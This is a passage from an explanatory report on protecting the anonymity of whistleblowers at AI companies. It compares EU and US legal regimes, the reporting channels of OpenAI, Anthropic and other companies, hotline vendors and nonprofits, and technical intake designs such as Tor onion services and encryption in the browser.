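The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), has much stricter rules on identity than SB 53, but it does not guarantee anonymity. It sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. Article 9 requires the channel to protect the identity of the reporter and of anyone else named in the report, and to keep out unauthorised staff. An impartial person or department must follow up on the report. The company must acknowledge the report within seven days and then give feedback within three months. An outside firm that runs the channel must meet the same safeguards.

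The central rule, in Article 16, is that nobody beyond the authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports may learn who sent one without the reporter's explicit consent. The rule also covers any other information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity "directly or indirectly", which includes clues that shrink an anonymity set. In the earlier example, an intake officer who told a manager that a complaint concerned one particular meeting would have narrowed the search to five people, and would arguably have broken Article 16 even without naming the reporter.

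The exception applies when EU or national law requires disclosure of the reporter's identity in an official investigation or a court case, for instance so that accused people can defend themselves. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The reporter must be told beforehand, with written reasons from the authority, unless telling her would jeopardise the investigation or the proceedings. The name of someone who reports confidentially can therefore be disclosed lawfully, and a reporter who wants to rule that out has to withhold it from the start.

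Article 6 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports and follow them up. An anonymous reporter who is later identified and suffers retaliation has the same protection as one who gave their name.

It is less clear whether the Directive prevents a company from looking for the reporter, because it contains no express rule against searching. If the intake team gives a report to the security department and asks for a name, it has shown identifying information to people who are not authorised to see it, which Article 16 forbids. But if the employee goes to a regulator instead, and the regulator puts the allegation to the company, the company can compare it with access logs it already owns. The regulator may have disclosed no more than it had to, and the company has disclosed nothing. A lawyer could still argue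 that the search hinders reporting or amounts to a threat of retaliation, both of which the Directive forbids.

Article 18 requires companies and authorities to keep a record of every report for no longer than is necessary and proportionate, but sets no fixed period. If someone reports by phone on a recorded line, the recipient may, with the caller's consent, keep the recording or a full transcript, and must offer the caller the chance to correct and sign any transcript. A recorded voice or a signature can identify someone who is trying to stay anonymous, so a written report is usually safer.

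An acknowledgement can also reveal who made the report, for example if a regulator's letter arrives at a shared address. Authorities may skip the acknowledgement if they reasonably believe it would put the reporter's identity at risk. The Directive has no matching exception for a company's own channel.

Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who breaches the duty to keep a reporter's identity confidential. It lists this breach separately from retaliation, so a company could face a penalty for revealing who made a report even if it did not retaliate. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each state sets the amounts. States must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

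The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, shareholders, managers, trainees, volunteers, former staff, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of their connection to the reporter. Under Article 24, a company cannot use an employment contract or arbitration agreement to take these rights away.

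### How it applies to the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Before then, Pingen explains, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the AI Office's reporting tool, although some could already rely on the Directive if their report also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

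The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act a few days before that date, coming into force on 27 July. It did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. This affects whistleblowers indirectly, because the Directive protects reports of actual or likely breaches. Someone who reports today that a hiring system lacks the documentation required of high-risk systems may be reporting a failure to follow a rule that does not apply yet.

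The Omnibus also created a way for a company to potentially see a report. When the AI Office investigates certain AI systems, including those built on the same company's general-purpose model, the company now has a right to see the Office's file, except for confidential information and the Office's internal documents. These exceptions should prevent the company from learning a reporter's name, but the article on access does not mention whistleblowers, and a document can identify its source without being labelled confidential.

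People who report to EU bodies have the same protection from retaliation as those who report to national authorities. The duty of secrecy is less certain, because Article 16 is addressed to member states and so binds a national regulator more clearly than it binds the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office has promised strict confidentiality and restricted access to reports. In a guide to the Directive written before Article 87 took effect, Koivula and Koch expected that people who reported through a national authority would probably have the strongest protection.

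Their guide identifies several other limits. The reporter's professional relationship with the company must fall under EU law, through either a workplace in the EU or an EU contract, so an engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract is not protected even if she reports a breach of the AI Act. It is also unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which employees may be the only people to witness. National law is also uneven. Every member state had formally adopted the Directive by July 2025, but the Commission had found weaknesses in several states' laws, including in their protection against retaliation, and not every authority accepts anonymous reports.

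### US securities law

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at private US companies, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Securities law fills part of the gap when a company has misled investors about a danger. If a company tells investors that its model passed a safety test it failed, an employee could report that as possible fraud.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of every company listed on a US stock exchange to have procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission" of employees' concerns about accounting or auditing. The committee consists of independent directors, so the chief executive does not formally control these reports. The section does not require procedures for other concerns, such as a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, though a listed company may use the same hotline for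 every kind of complaint. A company without the required procedures can lose its stock exchange listing, but the section contains no separate penalty for trying to find out who used them. It does not apply to AI developers that have not listed their shares.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stricter duty. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. Like Article 16 in Europe, this covers identifying details as well as names. The main exceptions are when the SEC has to give the information to a defendant in a public proceeding, and when it shares a report with other authorities, which generally must also keep it confidential. A person can also stay anonymous to the SEC by reporting through a lawyer.

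The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to LawAI, lawyers for OpenAI employees relied on such rules when they wrote to the SEC about the company's exit agreements. The rule does not mention attempts to identify a whistleblower. A search meant to frighten someone out of talking to the SEC might well count as impeding, but it would be harder to argue that a quiet comparison of access logs does.

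In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only within their company. That protection includes double back pay and a direct route to federal court. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, said that it fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. Because he had not gone to the SEC, the court ruled that he was not a "whistleblower" under the act.

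An employee whose employer identifies her after she uses an audit committee's anonymous hotline cannot rely on Dodd-Frank unless she had also reported to the SEC. She still has a claim under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports, but she normally has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. These limits are a stronger reason to report a securities matter outside the company than the statistic about 90% of retaliation cases.

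Protection under Section 806 has also depended on who counts as an employee. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases brought under it, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court confirmed that the section also covers contractors' employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) use this history in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to argue for broad definitions in AI law.

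Federal trade secrets law gives whistleblowers another reason to keep a disclosure confidential. Since 2016 it has given people immunity for revealing a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover posting the same document online, or reporting a danger that the person knows to be legal, even in confidence.

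### The federal bill and the states

Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill written for AI staff, in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It went to the committee responsible for labour. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, records no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues compared them in August 2026.

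The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with damages and double back pay. A company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report.

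That is the only confidentiality term in Gitau and colleagues' summary of the bill, and it concerns the company's secrets. The summary lists no duty to offer an anonymous channel, no duty to keep the reporter's name from the company, and no civil penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on impeding reports, and protection for outside evaluators who have access to unreleased models under a written agreement. Their summary of amendments does not include a ban on trying to identify a reporter, although one would fit beside the ban on impeding reports.

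Under the bill, a report of danger would qualify only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the phrase is undefined and gives employers a ready defence. It could also make anonymity harder by leading an employee to describe what the company did when someone raised the problem, which few people are likely to know. If she raised it herself, the description may identify her.

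Legal protection for whistleblowers varies by state. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception, since LawAI describes a statute there that protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues listed AI laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, some in force and others under consideration. They note that an employee might want to report a breach of these laws, but that the federal bill would not protect such a report because it covers only violations of federal law.

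### The regimes compared

The federal bill's column follows the summary by Gitau and colleagues. National laws in the EU may go further than the Directive.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU Directive, including AI Act reports | US securities law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must anonymity be offered? | Yes, by large frontier developers, to covered employees | Each member state decides | Yes, by listed companies, for accounting and auditing concerns; the SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer | No duty listed |
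| May the operator try to identify the reporter? | No express ban | No express ban, but intake staff may not pass on the name or identifying clues | No express ban; a search that impedes contact with the SEC may break Rule 21F-17 | No ban listed |
| Who may learn the identity? | No rule for the internal channel; the Attorney General's hotline keeps it in confidence during the initial review | Authorised staff; others only with explicit consent or under a legal obligation in an investigation or court case | SEC staff and some other authorities; a defendant, if a public proceeding requires it | No rule listed |
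| What penalty follows? | None specific to breaking anonymity; for retaliation, court orders, legal fees and a fine of up to $10,000 | National penalties for breaching confidentiality, hindering a report or retaliating | Possible delisting for having no procedures; SEC action for impeding reports; double back pay for people who reported to the SEC and suffered retaliation | For retaliation, reinstatement, double back pay and damages; no civil penalty |
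| Who is covered? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for reports of legal violations; not contractors | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers, trainees, applicants, former staff and suppliers' workers | Listed companies' employees for the hotline; also staff of their subsidiaries and contractors under section 806; people who report to the SEC under Dodd-Frank | Current and former employees and independent contractors |

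## Choosing who receives and hosts the reports

The law seldom stops a company from trying to identify who made a report, so confidentiality depends heavily on who receives the report and who runs the servers it arrives on. These are often different organisations. An AI company may rent a web form from a vendor, have its own compliance staff read the reports, and pass the most serious cases to a committee of its board. A leak from the vendor, the staff or the committee can expose the reporter.

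The table compares the possible recipients. A contract or a national law can change these answers.

| Recipient | Who can read submissions | Who can order the host to hand over data | Whom it owes loyalty to | Can it get the problem fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's compliance or legal team | The team and anyone it consults | The operator; courts | The operator | Yes, if management agrees |
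| Board committee | Its directors, and usually the staff who prepare their papers | The operator, if it runs the committee's email; courts | The company as a whole | Yes, even against the chief executive |
| Hotline vendor paid by the operator | The operator's chosen staff; the vendor too, if it has a key | The operator, through the contract; courts | The operator, its customer | No, it only passes reports on |
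| Ombudsperson or law firm hired by the operator | The ombudsperson or lawyers, and whoever gets their summaries | Courts; the operator, as far as the contract allows | Usually the operator | Only by persuading the operator |
| Regulator | Authorised officials | Courts, and people with a legal right to see official files | The public | Yes, if the problem breaks a rule it enforces |
| Independent nonprofit | Its staff, and any experts it consults | Courts with power over the host | Its mission, and the reporter if it has agreed to act for them | No, it can advise or refer |

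The recipients who can fix a problem fastest tend to work alongside the people who might try to identify the reporter. A nonprofit outside the company has no reason to identify the reporter, but it also can't delay a model's release.

### Recipients inside the company

A compliance team can quickly ask an engineer about a test result, but its staff work for the company, as do the company's lawyers. In December 2025, Transformer pointed out that reports at OpenAI went through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. A month later, OpenAI gave its Compliance team the central role in handling reports. AIWI welcomed the change but found it unclear how independent that team is of the lawyers, HR and executives. Someone making a report could ask who appoints the head of compliance and who can fire them.

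A board committee is the natural recipient for a complaint about the chief executive. But directors are usually part-time and need staff to investigate. At Barclays, the chief executive ordered a search for the author of a complaint even though it had been sent to board members. A committee that wants to keep a report from management needs an inbox that the company's IT department does not run and its own budget for an investigator.

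### Vendors, ombudspersons and outside lawyers

A hotline vendor's customer is the operator, although employees may take the vendor for a neutral third party. Under EU data protection law the vendor is normally a *processor*, meaning it may handle personal data only on the customer's instructions. The University of Luxembourg's *Whistleblowing privacy notice* (2023) describes such a contract with EQS Group, a Munich company that sells the hotline software Integrity Line. According to the notice, EQS stores the encrypted reports but cannot read the personal data. NADA Germany's *Speak up*, the privacy notice for the German anti-doping agency's hotline, likewise states that only the agency can read the reports.

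These contracts protect the reporter from a curious vendor, but protect her much less from the operator. If an operator told its vendor to export connection records, or to start keeping them, the vendor would have no obvious ground to refuse unless the contract or the law gave it one. An operator that intends to keep its promise could have the contract require the vendor never to hand over traffic metadata, and to tell a named person outside management whenever somebody asks for it.

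The same terms would have to bind any other firm involved. A separate company, Business Keeper, runs NADA Germany's database, and the University of Luxembourg has a data processing agreement with the accounting firm KPMG.

An ombudsperson is an outsider who hears reports and, under a good mandate, passes on only what the reporter allows. Unlike a web form, a careful ombudsperson can notice that a detail narrows the possible sources to five people, ask the reporter whether it matters, and leave it out if it doesn't.

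Outside lawyers owe their duty to their client. If the operator hired the firm, the client is the operator, even if the lawyer who takes a reporter's call is sympathetic. A reporter can instead become the client by hiring a lawyer, who can often approach a regulator without naming them.

Ratings can hide these differences. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, has an item called "ombudsperson channel". A company can satisfy it by using any outsourced hotline provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each score ten out of ten on this item, apparently because they use a vendor's platform.

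### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other frontier AI company, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous written and spoken reports. OpenAI tells anonymous users that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Compliance manages the line and can send the reporter questions through it.

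That promise covers only metadata. Compliance still reads the content of reports, including any details that narrow down who could have sent them. The promise also can't cover records that OpenAI makes elsewhere, such as the logs of its own laptops and network.

In the published document, one link on the page with the promise leads to a short internal address, of a kind that normally works only on a company's own network. An employee who clicks it at work may leave a record on an OpenAI server. Another link in the document goes to the vendor's site, and using that link from a private device is safer.

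Many people may then handle a report of misconduct. After checking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI assigns it to an investigating team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, discusses the findings with partners such as HR, and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager".

Security's possible role in investigations matters because OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaking to the media, using unauthorised communication channels, and taking documents out of its IT systems "unless protected by law". The team investigating a report could therefore also be looking for whoever leaked the same facts. There is no sign that OpenAI has combined the two jobs, but it does not promise in the policy to keep them separate.

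OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety differently. Compliance reviews them with subject experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it. It may instead escalate the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. A reporter cannot count on the board seeing the report.

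How OpenAI protects a reporter's name depends on where she works. For everyone, it limits information to people with a "strict need-to-know", and the company decides who they are. Only in the EU appendix does OpenAI promise not to disclose a reporter's identity, or clues to it, beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. In Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, and that gives another company the reporter's name.

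### What Anthropic promises

The policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing severe risks from its models. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from the hotline vendor NAVEX, as AIWI explained in its first reading. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules. That policy is not public, so outsiders can't read the terms that govern most kinds of report.

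Anthropic states that it cannot identify people who report anonymously, but guarantees this only within the third-party tool. This is more candid than OpenAI's wording because people can see where the protection ends. The guarantee does not cover being identified through a company laptop or through an investigator's later questions to colleagues.

The February revision also gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might breach the RSP, which should catch misunderstandings early. But if an employee asks in her own name and then reports the same matter anonymously, she will be the obvious suspect.

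At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless the reporter chooses another leader. When AIWI wrote, the officer was Jared Kaplan, and complaints about him went to Anthropic's president. The officer understands the RSP and has the standing to act on a report, but may also have approved the decision at issue. The Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to the board.

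### When "we can't identify you" is true

Neither company has published the arrangements that would make its promise true. At a minimum, they would have to include the following.

| What would have to be true | How it could fail | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| The host, and every firm that carries its traffic, keeps no connection records | The application keeps none, but a firewall or cloud provider does | Only through an audit |
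| The contract bars the operator from getting such records or switching them on | The operator renegotiates the contract or changes vendor | No, unless the operator publishes the terms |
| Only a few named people hold keys to the reports, and none of them works in security or for the accused | An administrator adds another reader | No |
| Deletion reaches the backups | Old copies survive for years | Only if the vendor publishes its retention periods |
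| The tool removes hidden author details from uploaded files | A document carries its author's name | Not easily, but reporters can clean files themselves |
| The reporter uses a private device and network | The employer's network records the visit | The reporter controls this |

EQS Group, the vendor of Integrity Line, says in its marketing that it does not log IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), fingerprint devices or collect metadata. If that is right and covers the firms that host its servers, OpenAI's sentence about metadata could be literally true.

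EQS Group's *Security* page advertises daily backups, stored for several years in data centres in different places. A report that an operator has deleted might survive there in encrypted form and remain readable for as long as somebody keeps the key.

EQS Group also advertises AI-assisted case management that classifies reports, scores their severity and routes them to an investigator. Software needs readable text to do this, so a customer that relies on the vendor's assurance that no third party can see the content should ask where reports are decrypted and whether a readable copy remains afterwards.

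EQS cites certified data centres and yearly penetration tests, in which outside experts try to break in. These are good evidence of protection against intruders, but weak evidence of protection against a customer who wants to identify a critic, because that customer already has a login and a contract. Independent certification of the whistleblowing system is the kind of check that could settle the matter, but none of the nine AI companies scored any points for it from the Future of Life Institute.

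### One vendor on both sides

The web addresses of OpenAI's line, Meta's hotline and the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool all contain the name Integrity Line. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the address of the EU tool and shows that the Commission's separate complaints tool is on the same platform. EQS, which makes Integrity Line, therefore almost certainly supplies the software for at least two large AI companies and for the regulator that supervises them.

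EQS Group says that it encrypts each case separately, that the customer keeps the key, and that neither EQS nor other third parties can read the content. If that is accurate, a company such as OpenAI could not use its key to open a report made to the AI Office.

EQS customers choose between Amazon's cloud in the EU and private clouds in Germany, France or Switzerland, according to an August 2026 report by EU Cloud CoC, the body behind a European data protection code for cloud services. The choices that OpenAI, Meta and the Commission made are not public, so their data may or may not be stored in the same place. The separation that EQS describes therefore depends on encryption and access permissions, and any physical separation would be additional.

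The customers still share the software and the people who maintain it, so a serious flaw or a malicious update could affect both the companies' lines and the regulator's tool. EQS also earns money from both the companies and the regulator, though it could lose a great deal if information leaked between them.

It matters more to reporters who the customer is, because the customer holds the key. OpenAI should be unable to read reports sent to the AI Office, which holds its own key, but it can read those sent to its own page. An insider who trusts one Integrity Line page may therefore not get the same protection from another.

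### How outsiders have rated the policies

Independent groups have graded these systems mostly from documents. AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU Directive and with the principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It also checked OpenAI's claims against data from the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers included a labour lawyer, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. AIWI then sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already rewriting the policy.

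In January 2026 AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy had significantly or partially addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. That count combines significant and partial fixes, so it doesn't show how much remains to be fixed. AIWI found that OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim privilege over discussions of a report, and offers no appeal or direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. But OpenAI does not limit the anonymous line to employees covered by California's SB 53, so using it reveals little about a person's identity. AIWI called its review preliminary, and no fuller one seems to have followed by early December 2026.

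The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy from zero to ten on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. It published scores in winter 2025 and July 2026, the latter based on evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
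| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A low score may reflect a lack of information more than a bad system, since the Future of Life Institute gives zero where it has no information. Some scores also look wrong. OpenAI scored ten out of ten for anonymous two-way reporting in the winter ratings but zero in July, even though its new policy expressly offers this. Restoring the ten points would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic, so the order of the top three is not a useful guide for a reporter.

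The items on which all nine companies scored zero are more informative. They include how long a company keeps reports, whether it stores them in a secure system with an audit trail, and whether it measures results such as retaliation. These are among the facts a reporter would most want to know before trusting a channel.

The questionnaire also shows the limits of asking companies about themselves. According to Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all picked the strongest answer on independence in the winter round, saying that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Yet xAI named its legal department, HR and managers as the internal recipients of reports, and it specified no technical measures to protect anonymity. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so its current score is based on its earlier answers.

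### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders cannot see. The code forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees. Google has told the institute that it accepts anonymous reports and protects them with technical measures.

Meta's whistleblower policy is available to its staff but not to the public. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it is also developing a protocol for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Staff could report anonymously, and every report would go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Those people could act quickly, but a complaint about a release decision might well be about one of them. A separate route to the board would solve this, but Meta scores zero on whether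 it has one.

xAI has no public policy. Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index, but the institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of openness about internal whistleblowing, which at such companies includes yearly statistics. That practice is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to the industry to publish its policies, cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published figures on whistleblowing cases. AIWI found no major AI company that did. One company, which AIWI has not named, answered the appeal with a cease-and-desist letter, as The Information reported.

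Publishing a whistleblowing policy helps protect anonymity because employees can read it at home. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone had taken whistleblowing training, which would expose employees who had only tried to find out how to report.

### The AI Office

The AI Office's tool has the clearest separation from the companies. The company a report concerns doesn't pay for the tool, has no login and has no contract with its host. The European Commission says the Office has documented internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities. Outsiders can't check the server settings, as with the company lines, but the Office has much less reason than a company to want the reporter's name.

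The Office can also act on reports, because it enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models and supervises some AI systems directly. According to Latvijas Banka, these are mainly systems built by the provider of the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If someone reports a danger that breaks no rule in the Act, the Office may read the report sympathetically but take no action.

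### Third Opinion and Psst

Some insiders are unsure whether they have anything to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets them ask independent experts a question without disclosing confidential information. The insider submits the question over Tor and receives a login code. AIWI's staff then refine the wording with the insider, recruit suitable experts and relay the answers.

In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom worries that his lab does not publish its model evaluations, and he asks whether it should. AIWI's staff change his question to which considerations should decide whether to publish them, then collect answers from researchers over three weeks.

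Tom's question could have come from almost anyone at any lab, which protects him well. A question about one strange test result would get a more useful answer but reveal far more about its source. AIWI asks users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could tell where it came from.

AIWI itself hosts the service on dedicated servers in Germany and deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, which limits what anyone could later make it hand over. Until then, its staff can read them. The process normally includes a call with the camera off and no real names, but a voice can still identify someone. AIWI says it cannot guarantee anonymity, a willing expert or a correct answer. It will not act on a question without the insider's consent, so Third Opinion can help someone decide whether to report but cannot fix the problem.

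Psst, another nonprofit, receives reports itself. Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, which retells a Rest of World news article, describes it as a digital safe where AI workers in any country can record concerns and submit them through an encrypted channel. Psst can send a report to regulators, academic researchers or public interest groups. It is building relationships with trusted intermediaries who would judge a report's credibility without exposing the reporter. Mary Inman, a lawyer and founding board member, says the aim is to let workers speak up wherever they are based. Access to Psst could matter a great deal to a researcher in a country with weak whistleblower laws, but encryption gives her no legal claim if her employer fires her.

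Psst encourages people to include emails, test results and meeting notes so that the case does not rest on their word alone. But an access history or a hidden mark in those files can identify the person who supplied them. Before depositing anything, a worker should find out who the intermediaries are, when they can read the material, and whether Psst would ever act without asking the worker first.

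Nonprofits also have their own interests. AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, and Jennifer Gibson, one of the experts who reviewed OpenAI's policy for AIWI, co-founded and directs Psst. A group like this has little motive to expose a source, but it may be keener to make a story public than the person who made the report.

### Matching the recipient to the report

The best choice depends on who stands to lose from the report. If an engineer finds a fault that her managers would also want to fix, reporting it to the compliance team is quick and probably carries little risk. If the report accuses an executive, it should go to a board committee with its own inbox, or outside the company. A regulator is a good choice when the company has clearly broken a rule. If the danger she wants to report may not break any law, she would be wise to see her own lawyer first, and a nonprofit can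 help her find one.

An operator could also have an independent organisation host the channel, hold the only keys and rewrite each report before the company's staff see it, while the company stays responsible for fixing the problems reported. If the organisation depended on one AI company for its income, it might start to behave like that company's vendor. To reduce this risk, several companies could share the cost under long contracts that none of them could cancel alone.

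Saunders's proposal to send every report to several recipients at once makes anonymity harder to protect, because each additional reader may recognise the author or forward the text. If only five people could have written a report, its author might reasonably prefer to send it to one recipient she trusts, with an agreed date on which it goes to the others if nothing has happened.

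## Building an intake the company cannot read or trace

A recipient who wants to protect a whistleblower can still expose her if the recipient's systems collect records that someone else later obtains. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk by an engineer who works on SecureDrop, a whistleblowing system for newsrooms, starts from this problem. The authorities can ask a journalist's phone company or email provider who called or wrote, even if the journalist is loyal to the source. SecureDrop is designed so that the newsroom learns as little as possible about a source and therefore has less to reveal.

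An AI company is a harder adversary for such a system than most, because it is in effect the internet provider for staff in its offices. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that an internet service provider can capture all network traffic, while a large corporation can capture only some of it.

### One report, from laptop to investigator

If an engineer at an AI company sends a regulator two pages of text and a spreadsheet of test results, each stage of the transfer can leave a record.

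| Stage | What a careless system records | Who can read it | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Drafts, copied files, screenshots | The operator, on a device it manages | A personal device |
| Connecting | The site's name, the time, her internet address | Whoever runs the network; the host | A private network and Tor |
| Submitting | The report in readable form | The host | Encryption in the browser to a key the host doesn't have |
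| Attaching files | Author's name, editing times, exact size | Whoever opens or measures the file | Cleaning the file first; padding |
| Storing | Connection logs, backups, notification emails | The host, its suppliers, and anyone who can compel them | No address logging; short retention |
| Replying | An email address or phone number | The recipient | A mailbox that opens with a receipt code |
| Reading | Decrypted copies and printouts | The investigator and whoever administers the investigator's computer | A separate computer with no network connection |

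A whistleblower should write her report on a device that has never had the company's software on it, and send it over a network the company does not run. Monitoring software on a company laptop works on any network, including her home wifi. A personal phone on the office wifi avoids that software but still leaves traces in the network's logs. An encrypted web connection hides what she types, but usually not which site she visits, because her device looks up the site's name and generally sends it again in readable form when it connects.

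Tor hides the link between her address and the site by sending the connection through three computers, called relays, which volunteers run. Her browser chooses the relays and wraps each message in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer. The first relay's operator can see her address and the second relay's address, but not which site she is visiting. The second relay's operator can see only the relays on either side. The third relay's operator can see which site she is visiting, but not who she is. Linking her to the site requires information from both ends of the path. An observer who can watch both her connection and the site's might do this by matching the timing and volume of the traffic.

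SecureDrop runs as an *onion service*, a site that people can reach only through Tor. The reporter and the server each build a path into the Tor network, and the two paths meet inside it, so the server never receives the reporter's address. This is stronger than a promise to delete addresses, because nobody can reverse it by changing a setting.

Tor does not hide that she is using it, and an office firewall can often detect it. SecureDrop also warns that an observer could connect a visit to the newsroom's ordinary web page about sending tips, a visit to the Tor Project's site, some Tor traffic, and then the arrival of a submission. She should therefore read the instructions at home too.

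### Encrypting in the browser

The encryption on a web connection ends at the host's server, so the host can read a report unless the reporter's browser encrypts it before sending it. *Form data encryption*, by the French government software team SocialGouv, describes the usual method. The web page includes a *public key*, which anyone can use to lock a message. Only the matching private key can unlock it, and the people who will read the form keep that key themselves.

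The weakness of this method is that the host also supplies the web page. Someone who took over the server could send the reporter a page that uses a different key or copies her text elsewhere, and she would not notice. Tor Project's *[Feature proposal] Verification of onion service integrity* explains that existing web standards do not solve the problem because they depend on trusting the server.

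Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* describes a tool that might stop a host from secretly sending a doctored page to one reporter. The foundation, a US nonprofit, develops SecureDrop. Before the browser runs a site's code, WEBCAT compares it with a publicly logged list, so that every visitor gets the same code. A host could still publish bad code for everyone, but it would have to do so in the open. WEBCAT is still an early test version, available as a Firefox extension.

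Encryption in the browser also prevents the host from opening files to remove hidden data, such as the author's name and editing history. The reporter has to remove this data herself, or the browser has to do it before encrypting. Otherwise the recipient must remove it after decrypting the files, when they could already have seen it. Dangerzone, another tool from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, turns each page of a document into an image and builds a new file from the images. This leaves most hidden data behind and protects the recipient from malicious files. It can't remove an identifying mark in the text itself, and a spreadsheet loses its formulas.

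A file's size can also identify it. An operator that sees an encrypted upload leave its network could look for an internal document of the same size. GlobaLeaks, an open-source system for running whistleblowing sites, adds random padding of about 5% to the files it stores, according to its *Encryption protocol*. The padding hides a file's exact size from someone who gets hold of the server's disk, but does not disguise the size of the original upload.

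### Storage, replies and reading

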